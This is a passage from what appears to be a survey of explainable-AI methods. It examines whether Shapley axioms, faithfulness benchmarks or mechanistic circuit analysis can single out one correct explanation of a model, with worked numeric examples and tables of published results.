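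## Whether axioms single out one correct attribution

Supporters of Shapley values prefer them to other attributions because they are provably the only division of credit that satisfies a certain set of axioms, which are properties the supporters say any fair division should have. Anyone who accepts all the axioms must therefore accept Shapley values.

### Shapley's theorem

The theorem is about games. A game consists of players and a function v that gives a value v(S) to every group S of players, with v(∅) = 0. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) lists four properties of Shapley's division:

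- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same value to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two. Multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the shares by the same constant.

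*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines the proof that no other division satisfies axioms of this kind. The proof starts with unanimity games, where a group is worth 1 if it contains every member of some set T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get nothing, and the members of T split the 1 equally, getting 1/|T| each. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the shares in all other games.

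For the model f = x₁ · x₂² + 2.5 · x₃ at (3, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the game is 3 times the unanimity game for x₁ and x₂ plus 2.5 times the unanimity game for x₃ alone. In functional ANOVA, 3 is the joint effect of x₁ and x₂, and 2.5 is the separate effect of x₃. Anyone who accepts the axioms must split every interaction equally among its features, so x₁ and x₂ get 1.5 each and x₃ gets 2.5.

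Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a slightly different list of axioms. They replaced linearity with consistency, which means that a feature's score can't fall if the feature adds at least as much to every group as before, and argued that this made symmetry unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that this is wrong. A method can explain the product x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (1, 1, 1) by adding the features in that fixed order and giving each one the change it causes. If the features are almost always zero in the data, x₃ gets nearly all the credit, yet the method meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected theorem that includes a form of symmetry. It takes as given the rule that turns a set of present features into an input for the model.

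### Two sets of axioms for continuous features

A player is either in a group or not, but a continuous feature can also take values between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods then satisfy the four axioms. They obtained uniqueness by treating attribution as a problem economists had already studied: how to share a cost among people who demand different amounts of a service.

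They add the requirement that a feature's units make no difference, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. One further axiom then determines the method:

- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of the feature never gets a lower score. The only method that satisfies this along with the other axioms is Baseline Shapley, which computes Shapley values with baseline masking.
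- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. The only method that satisfies this along with the other axioms is Integrated Gradients.

Each method violates the other's axiom. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 2, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 lowers the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ from 1 to 0, because the method credits only the smaller feature. The Baseline Shapley score of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.

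Sundararajan and Najmi find the Integrated Gradients result for the cube "a bit more principled". They note that, with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients evaluates an image at different brightnesses, while Baseline Shapley evaluates images that mix black pixels with real ones. Neither point proves that proportionality matters more than demand monotonicity. Sarpong and Commey conclude that which of two methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. In the three-feature model, that preference determines whether x₂ ranks above x₁ or ties with it.

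### One model, many games

Shapley's theorem applies to a model only after someone has turned the model into a game. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways to do this, including the different masking rules, and argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. The theorem still holds for any one game, but it provides no basis for choosing that game over another.

The axioms also apply to the game v, not the model f. Conditional masking can therefore give credit to a feature that f ignores, as in Janzing and colleagues' example, because the feature still changes v and the dummy axiom doesn't cover it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features and was trained on data from 442 patients.

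Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten features identical scores. After that, no two patients shared a value for any feature, so knowing any one feature was enough to identify the patient. Whichever feature came first in a random order got all the credit, and each feature came first equally often. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

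Another choice is which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final decision. They found that the signs of the scores and the most important feature could differ. Suppose that a lender's model computes the log-odds

3a + 2b + 2c − 3.5

and approves a loan if the result is positive. For an applicant with a = b = c = 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for the log-odds are 3, 2 and 2, so a ranks first. For the decision, any two features are enough for approval and no single one is, so each gets 1/3 and all three tie.

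Deep-SHAP loses the guarantee because it applies Shapley values layer by layer, so its scores, like DeepLIFT's, depend on how the network computes the function. For x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, x₃ gets 1/2 if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. The Shapley value of x₃ for the whole function is 1/3 in both cases.

Even after choosing a method and an output to explain, a user must still choose a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant may need a baseline that matches them in age and other features they can't change, so that only changeable features get credit. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes recent theoretical criteria for choosing the value function. These criteria could narrow the choice, but a user needs a reason to accept them, as with the original axioms.

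### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software's results with exact Shapley values on small classifiers with true-or-false features, for which exact calculation is possible. The software ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases. Huang and Marques-Silva also questioned the exact values.

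Their objection relies on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features. The function outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley value is 0.17 for x₁ and −0.12 for each of the others, so x₁ ranks first by both signed and absolute value. When the other features are unknown, learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value includes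 this effect.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all for at least one input. Over all combinations of function and input, the shares are about 10% and 0.2%.

The problem also occurs when a model predicts a number rather than true or false. *Explainability is Not a Game*, the version published in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is always 1 for honours students and depends on household and field of study for everyone else. For one honours student, honours status gets a score of 0, household 0.08 and field of study −0.5, although honours status alone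 guarantees the prediction.

None of this contradicts Shapley's theorem. In the four-feature example, x₁ isn't a dummy, because it changes the output at other inputs. The scores measure how the average output changes as features become known, while logical relevance concerns what guarantees this particular output. Switching between marginal and conditional masking wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the examples treat all inputs as equally likely, so the features are independent and both kinds of masking give the same scores.

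*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objections that other definitions of Shapley values exist and that its classifiers are toy examples. Marques-Silva and Huang, who in 2023 called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", have since moved towards the first objection. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva accept that Shapley values are unique for a given game. They blame the game that SHAP uses and propose another based on logical explanations.

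A simple game of this kind gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. An irrelevant feature scores 0, because adding it can never make an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant feature gets a positive score. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. This division and SHAP's each satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own game, so the axioms don't determine which is right.

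The logical game also has drawbacks. Huang and Marques-Silva argued that scores that respect relevance would be hard to compute, even for some classifiers whose SHAP scores are easy to compute. For numerical outputs, the user must decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists alternatives from other researchers, including power indices, which measure voters' influence.

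### Different models with the same scores

A game with n players assigns a value to each of 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty groups, but an attribution has only n scores, so many games share the same Shapley values. In one game, each of three players adds 1 to any group they join. In another, players 1 and 2 are duplicates who contribute 2 whether one or both are present, and player 3 adds 1. Each player's Shapley value is 1 in both games.

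In the second game, someone who adds players one at a time and wants the value to rise quickly should add one of the duplicates last, but in the first game the order makes no difference. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that any game with three or more players can be altered to restrict which orders are best without changing the Shapley values. It attributes this problem to the linearity axiom.

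Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. One feature is enough to show the difficulty. Compare

f = x and f = 4x − 3x²

at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Both functions rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1. But the slope at x = 1 is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second. A user who takes the positive score as advice to increase x would be right about the first model and wrong about the second. A score of zero can mislead too. The function x − x² gets a score of 0 at the same point, where its slope is −1.

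The theorem concerns methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline. SHAP with marginal masking has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients when the model is smooth enough along the path. Bilodeau and colleagues left conditional masking to future work.

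They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose that the user wants to know what happens when a feature moves by up to δ in either direction. Let F₀ be the set of models with one behaviour in this range, such as increasing, and F₁ the set with another, such as decreasing. The user sees only the attribution and concludes that the model is in F₁ with probability h, which can depend on the attribution in any way. Then

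specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h for any model in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h for any model in F₁

A user who ignores the attribution and chooses F₁ with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which sum to 1. A useful attribution should allow the user to achieve a sum greater than 1.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take values throughout the range and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range.
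2. The possible models include functions that have the behaviour in question inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can compute such functions.

Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the user has no guarantee of doing better than by guessing.

The proof constructs two models with different behaviour and the same score. Suppose x = 1, δ = 0.1 and the baseline is 0. The first model is f = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.9, then follows 3 − 2x. It decreases throughout the range from 0.9 to 1.1, but its score, f(1) − f(0), is also 1. The user must therefore respond to both models with the same h. Specificity can't exceed 1 − h and sensitivity can't exceed h, so their sum can't exceed 1. Changing the slope outside the range makes it possible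 to combine any local behaviour with any score.

This theorem shows that methods with both completeness and linearity can fail at certain tasks. Others sometimes misreport it. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy "a small set of reasonable desiderata", and infer that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and the theorem isn't about disagreement. In the one-feature example, all complete methods give a score of 1, and none of them reveals the slope.

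The gradient isn't complete, but it does give the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that it therefore perfectly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. This is true for any one differentiable model, but their proof chooses the size of the change separately for each model. No single size works for all differentiable models, because a function can be flat at x and rise steeply just beside it. As with the wiggly functions that Günther and colleagues studied, the gradient is informative only if something limits how fast it can change.

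### Worst cases and trained models

The theorem is about the worst model in each set, but ordinary training doesn't select models to make an explanation fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case, using the models f = a · xⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They proved that for certain baselines, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these models.

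That is better than tossing a coin, but at most slightly better than always guessing that the function decreases. For n = 2 and a baseline with mean zero, which the proof assumes, the score has the wrong sign for 29% to 31% of models, while always guessing a decrease would be wrong for 31%.

They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wines, credit approvals, chess endings, proteins and abalone) and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. There were two tasks:

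- Recourse: would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it? The test used the signed score.
- Spurious features: is the output unusually sensitive to the feature? The test used the size of the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. They compared the attributions with these answers at 40 thresholds.

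| Methods | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Near chance in almost all tests | Near chance |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Sometimes much better than chance | Near chance |

They suggest that the simpler methods did better on tabular data because the networks used for it were simpler. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten per image. The poor results may not apply to larger regions, which are closer to what people look for in a heatmap.

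The recourse results also depend partly on how the test uses the scores. In a linear model, the SHAP score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so it has the opposite sign to the slope βᵢ whenever the feature is below its mean. A test that compares the signed score with a fixed threshold can therefore perform close to chance even for a linear model, although dividing the score by xᵢ − μᵢ would give the slope exactly.

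This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the mean as its baseline than with each feature's minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so with that baseline the score keeps the sign of the slope. The experiments show that a common way of using these scores is unreliable, but not that a user who corrects for the baseline would do as badly. The theorem does cover users who make such corrections, but it is only a worst-case result.

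Knowledge about the model can remove the worst cases. Suppose the user knows that the prediction either never falls or never rises as a feature increases, whatever the other features are. This rules out 4x − 3x². If the baseline is below the input, a positive score from Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley then means that the prediction never falls as the feature increases. Limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, because the proof can use gentler slopes.

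### Querying the model directly

A user with a precise question about the model's behaviour may not need an attribution. In the one-feature example, f = x and f = 4x − 3x² both equal 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1.1 the first rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.77. One extra evaluation of each function shows the effect of a small increase in x, which the score does not show.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this idea into a test for spurious features. The test evaluates the model at random points in the range and classifies the model as sensitive to the feature if the output changes. It never flags a feature that has no effect. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate, the probability of detecting a real effect approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

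Suppose the output can change by at most 1 unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect whether the output changes by at least 0.01 as the feature rises by up to 0.05. Five evenly spaced evaluations are then enough for one feature. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of such effects.

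The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method isn't practical for searching a whole photograph for unknown combinations of pixels. The user also has to know which features to change and by how much. The method works for testing a suspected watermark, but a user looking for an unexpected flaw may still need an attribution to decide where to look.

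## Whether tests can identify the most faithful explanation

Axioms don't single out one attribution method, but an experiment might still show which method is the most faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests of explanations, and sorts the tests into 41 groups. Tests of faithfulness either compare an explanation with a known correct answer, or change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

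### Benchmarks with a known answer

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) used LIME and SHAP to identify the most important feature for each of 3,916 poisonous mushrooms. The two methods ranked different features first for 1,527 of them, and nothing in the data could show which was right.

To get data with known correct explanations, researchers generated strings of symbols from a grammar, a set of rules for building strings from smaller pieces. A string is positive if building it used one of the rules more often than a set limit, and the correct explanation consists of the symbols that this rule produced. For example, with a limit of two, 11000000 is positive because the rule that produces "00" was used three times, and the explanation is the last six symbols.

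SHAP matched the grammar better than LIME did, and the match got worse as the grammars gained more rules. But the grammar determines which features produced the label in the data, not which features the classifier used. Yalcin and colleagues tested only strings that the classifier had labelled correctly, and a classifier can reach the right label using different features. They also found that explanations were more accurate for more accurate classifiers. The worse results on complex data may therefore mean that the classifiers learned the rules less well, not that SHAP explained them less faithfully.

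Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the correct importances from the trained model instead. They define the importance of each part of the input as the change in the model's output when they alter that part. Their image test uses silhouettes of artificial birds assembled from six parts, such as the beak, wings and tail. They compare each explanation with the correct importances by overlap, by how well the explanation separates important pixels from random ones (0.5 is chance), and by a measure of divergence (lower is better).

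| Method | Overlap | Separation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |

Even when the correct explanation is known, which method scores best depends on how we measure distance from it. LIME comes last on overlap but first on the other two measures. It divides the image into patches that separate the bird from the background, which helps it pick out important pixels even when it assigns importance to the wrong parts of the bird.

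Which method scores best can also depend on how the test defines the correct answer. In the test on tabular data, a neural network had three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's correct importance was the change in the output when its value fell by one step. The gradient had an average overlap of 0.98 with this answer, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients, 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME. But the change over such a small step measures almost the same thing as the gradient. Measuring the change when each feature is set to zero can reverse the features' order. For x² + 1.5z at (1, 1), the gradient is larger for x, but setting z to zero changes the output more.

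The methods don't converge in this test, even though the model is small and the correct explanation is known. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't report how well the methods agree with one another, but each method's overlap with the correct explanation limits how much they can agree. If the scores in each explanation sum to 1, the overlap between two explanations is 1 minus half the total absolute difference between their scores, so the triangle inequality applies. LIME and the gradient can then overlap by at most 0.56 + (1 − 0.98) = 0.58 on average.

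The conflict between Shapley values and logical relevance causes the same difficulty. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the words "very" and "good" are enough to guarantee a simple model's score for a review, yet Shapley values rank "nice" above "very". A method that correctly computes one of these answers will fail a benchmark that adopts the other.

Some benchmarks measure plausibility by comparing explanations with human annotations, such as the words people mark as relevant. In the newsgroup posts that Ribeiro and colleagues studied, few annotators would mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so an explanation that correctly showed the classifier's reliance on this word would score badly. Dembinsky and colleagues add that when a heatmap looks wrong, a person can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. If both are at fault, the heatmap may even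 look right.

### Removing and restoring features

Removal tests don't need a known answer. They assume that changing the features an explanation ranks highest should affect the prediction most. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight tests based on altered inputs into a common mathematical form. The table includes six tests of this kind, plus remove-and-retrain, which falls outside that framework because it changes the model.

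| Test | What the tester does | Sign of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the top-ranked features | The prediction falls sharply |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the top-ranked features | The prediction stays high |
| Deletion | Removes features in ranked order | The prediction falls quickly |
| Insertion | Restores features in ranked order | The prediction rises quickly |
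| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of features | The prediction falls most for sets with high total scores |
| Infidelity | Perturbs the input at random | The scores predict the size of each change |
| Remove-and-retrain | Removes the top-ranked features from the data and trains a new model | The new model is much less accurate |

These tests can give contradictory results even when the model is fully known. In the example f = x₁ · x₂² + 2.5 · x₃ at (3, 1, 1), the prediction is 5.5. The next table shows the output after removing or restoring each method's top-ranked feature, and then its top two, with missing features set to zero.

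| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.5, then 0 | 0, then 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 2.5, then 2.5 | 0, then 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3, then 0 | 2.5, then 2.5 |
| Occlusion | 2.5, then 2.5 | 0, then 3 |
| Shapley values | 3, then 0 | 2.5, then 2.5 |

On average, the gradient does best on deletion and worst on insertion. Its ranking starts with x₂ and x₃, and removing these two eliminates both terms of the formula. But restoring x₂ has no effect until x₁ is also restored. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three other tests, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, can likewise rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

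Removal tests tend to favour methods built on the same kind of removal, as in the experiments of Han and colleagues. When a tester removes one feature, the fall in the prediction is that feature's occlusion score, provided the test and occlusion use the same masking rule. No method can therefore beat occlusion on a comprehensiveness test of one feature. If the tester keeps only one feature instead, the method that gives no credit for interactions does best, because its scores measure what each feature does alone.

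Faithfulness correlation can favour different methods depending on how many features are removed at once. In the three-feature example, removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 3, 3 and 2.5. Occlusion's scores are also 3, 3 and 2.5, so their correlation with these drops is 1, while the Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 have a correlation of −1. If two features are removed at a time, the correlation is −1 for occlusion and 1 for Shapley values. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) used this test, replacing removed features with baseline values, and found Shapley values the most faithful on smaller datasets. But KernelSHAP fits its scores to the effects of removing sets of features, so the test resembles the method's own calculation.

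Some tests measure how well an explanation's scores predict the model's output on a set of altered inputs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for any such test, one can define an explanation method that picks the scores that do best on it, and so wins by definition. Choosing the test is then equivalent to choosing a neighbourhood and a loss in Han and colleagues' framework, which includes LIME, SHAP and the gradient.

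Like masking, removal tests can create unrealistic inputs, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing features mattered. Saifullah and colleagues tried to limit this effect by replacing between 10% and 80% of the features at random and choosing the replacements that reduced accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the input being unrealistic. But a replacement could also reduce accuracy less because it leaves some of the information in place.

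Remove-and-retrain avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new model without the top-ranked features, but the explanation being tested describes the old model. Suppose two features are always equal and the old model uses only the first. After the tester removes the first feature, the new model can use the second and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation of the old model fails the test. The bird benchmark avoids both problems because its training images include birds with missing parts, but the developer must train the model with the test in mind.

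### Predicting the model's output from real data

Rawal and colleagues designed a test called AXE that needs neither a known answer nor artificial inputs. It follows three principles:

- Local contextualization: the test should allow the best explanation to differ between inputs.
- Model relativism: it should allow the best explanation to differ between models.
- On-manifold evaluation: the result should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

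AXE scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores, regardless of sign.
2. Find the k examples in the dataset that are closest to the input on these features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input and report how often the prediction is right.

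Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). One test finds the examples with a similar value of the explanation's top feature, and scores the explanation by the share of them that have the same output. For the input (2, 2), an explanation that ranks x₁ first scores about 1. An explanation that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.5, because half of the examples with a similar x₂ have an output of 0. A test that adds noise to the top feature can't distinguish these explanations if the noise is small, since the output stays at 1 either way. Larger noise would distinguish them but also produce unrealistic inputs.

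The main experiment used ten models that base their decisions on race or gender alone but switch to one or two innocuous features on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. For all ten models, AXE gave higher scores to explanations that named race or gender (0.96 to 1.00) than to explanations that named an innocuous feature (0.68 to 0.77). A test that perturbs the top feature got the order wrong for three models, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed for seven. On ordinary models, these two tests also ranked random explanations surprisingly high.

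This is good evidence that perturbation tests share the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP, but weaker evidence that AXE identifies the features a model uses. If x₂ always equals x₁, the two features predict the output equally well, so AXE can't penalise an explanation that names x₂ when the model uses x₁. The experiment didn't include this case, because its innocuous features were much worse than race or gender at predicting the output. A method that selected features using neighbours' outputs would also have an advantage on AXE, just as occlusion has on removal tests.

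Small samples can make AXE's scores look more precise than they are. Rawal and colleagues used five neighbours to compare four explanations of a single diabetes prediction. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4, so only one neighbour separates each explanation from the next in the ranking.

In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the three principles to the Rashomon set. They argue that explanations should help people tell apart models that predict equally well but work differently. Some benchmarks treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation and score other explanations against them with measures such as rank agreement and sign agreement. If two models have coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), any explanation that gives both features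 positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets full marks for rank and sign agreement on both models.

Part of the problem is that these measures use only order and sign, which are the same for both models. A measure of the distance between scores could distinguish the models. But the coefficients also stay the same for every input, while the features' contributions vary. At (1, 2), with a baseline of zero, the contributions are 0.7 and 0.6 in one model and 0.5 and 0.6 in the other, so the features' ranking differs between the models. The follow-up paper reuses the results for the ten deceptive models, so it doesn't provide further experimental support for AXE.

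### How far the tests agree

Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other. The method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another.

Saifullah and colleagues found more mixed results for document-processing models. They ranked the 13 explanation methods on each faithfulness measure and calculated Spearman's correlation between the measures. One measure, Faithfulness Estimate, perturbs features and checks whether the changes in the prediction match the features' scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026).

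| Measure | Correlation with the other faithfulness measures |
|---|---|
| Two measures based on deletion, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, Faithfulness Estimate | Strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-N | Moderate, at about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Weak, and only with Faithfulness Estimate |
| Infidelity, Monotonicity | None |

Infidelity and Monotonicity probably failed as measurements, because Infidelity gave almost every method the same score and Monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was usually 0. In the three-feature example, changing the number of removed features reversed the result of faithfulness correlation, but here the methods' rankings were very similar whether the test removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features.

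The strong correlations don't prove that the five measures are right, because all of them remove features using the same groups and baselines and so could share the same errors. The explanation methods also used these groups and baselines, which may have helped occlusion become the most faithful method overall. This overlap can't explain the whole ranking, though. Raw attention weights don't involve removing features and were still among the four best methods for faithfulness, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which do involve removal, were not.

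Methods that scored well still disagreed about which features mattered to the model. For one collection of scanned documents, up to 80% of the features that raw attention ranked as most important were parts of the image. Integrated Gradients, another of the four best methods, assigned more importance to the text.

### Whether stating the task settles the choice

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why tests disagree: people may have rival ideas of faithfulness, they may share one idea that leaves some choices open, or the tests may be imperfect measures of the same quantity. They argue that the second reason explains most of the differences. A faithful explanation makes a true claim about the model, but an attribution doesn't specify what that claim is. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the top features, while sufficiency tests whether those features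 are enough to produce it. On this view, the purpose of an explanation should determine which test to use.

The main example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement counts against explanations that credit a feature the model never used, which conditional masking can produce.

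However, the interpretation doesn't prescribe a single way to choose the reasons. In its two examples, a lender can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 2 points for income and 2 for credit history. If those who only just passed average 5 and 4, the main reason is income. If all applicants average 4 and 6, it is credit history. Both answers are accurate, and the purpose of the notice doesn't clearly favour one reference group.

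Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a more elaborate procedure, which uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, then reports the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of reasons, this is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation with a particular weighting of the sets of factors. A perfect result on that test would therefore add no evidence that the procedure is right. They find that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind the procedure and leaves others unresolved.

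A test can identify the most faithful explanation if the task specifies what to change, what to compare the result with and how to score it. The test can then show how closely a method approximates the correct scores, although a user with such a precise question could often query the model directly. If the user asks only for the most faithful explanation, the disagreement over methods becomes a disagreement over which test to use. Tests can still help reject bad explanations. For example, if a method does no better than random scores on a range of tests that remove features in different ways, there is little reason to trust its ranking for any purpose.

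## Whether explanations of a network's internals are unique

Rankings of input features might disagree because they leave out the model's mechanism. SHAP and LIME, for example, depend only on a model's outputs, not on how it computes them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation itself by finding an understandable algorithm inside the trained network. If each network contained exactly one such algorithm, that algorithm would be a natural candidate for the ideal explanation.

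### Circuits, interventions and causal alignment

A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components said to carry out a given behaviour. In a small network, the components are neurons and the connections between them. In a language model, they are usually larger parts, such as attention heads, and researchers call the connections between them edges.

Researchers test a circuit by changing the network's internal activity. They can switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same. In activation patching, they save some components' activations from one input and insert them while the network processes another.

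Causal alignment uses such swaps to compare a network with a proposed algorithm. Take the function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. One algorithm for it is

P = A or B, Q = A and B, output = P and not Q

For the input (1, 0), Q is 0 and the output is 1. If we set Q to 1, its value for (1, 1), the output changes to 0. If a group of neurons represents Q, copying their activations from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) should also change the network's output to 0. Intervention interchange accuracy (IIA) is the share of all input pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after such a swap. An IIA of 1 for every intermediate step means the alignment is perfect.

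### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these criteria leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is small enough for an exhaustive search, and tried two strategies:

- Where, then what: find the circuits that reproduce the network's output on their own, then look for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that match the activations of their neurons.
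- What, then where: start with an algorithm made of logic gates, then look for groups of neurons that are causally aligned with its intermediate steps.

| What they searched for | Criterion | Number that met it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Correct output for all test inputs | 85 |
| Interpretations of these circuits | Gates consistent with every neuron's activations | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
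| Algorithms | At least one alignment with an IIA of 1 | Both of the two tested |
| Alignments of these algorithms | An IIA of 1 | 159 |

Neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. Tests of all 56 suitable formulas on another XOR network found four with perfect alignments.

The explanations differ less than one would expect from the counts. Two circuits count as different even if one is just the other plus a connection that has no effect. Many interpretations are also close variants of each other. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and some differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of values that never occurs.

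Other explanations differ in the cut-off they use to read an activation as 0 or 1. For example, one neuron's activation is below 0.151 when exactly one input is on, between 0.151 and 0.397 when neither is, and above 0.397 when both are. The neuron distinguishes equal inputs from unequal ones if the cut-off is 0.151, but distinguishes both inputs being on from every other case if it is 0.397.

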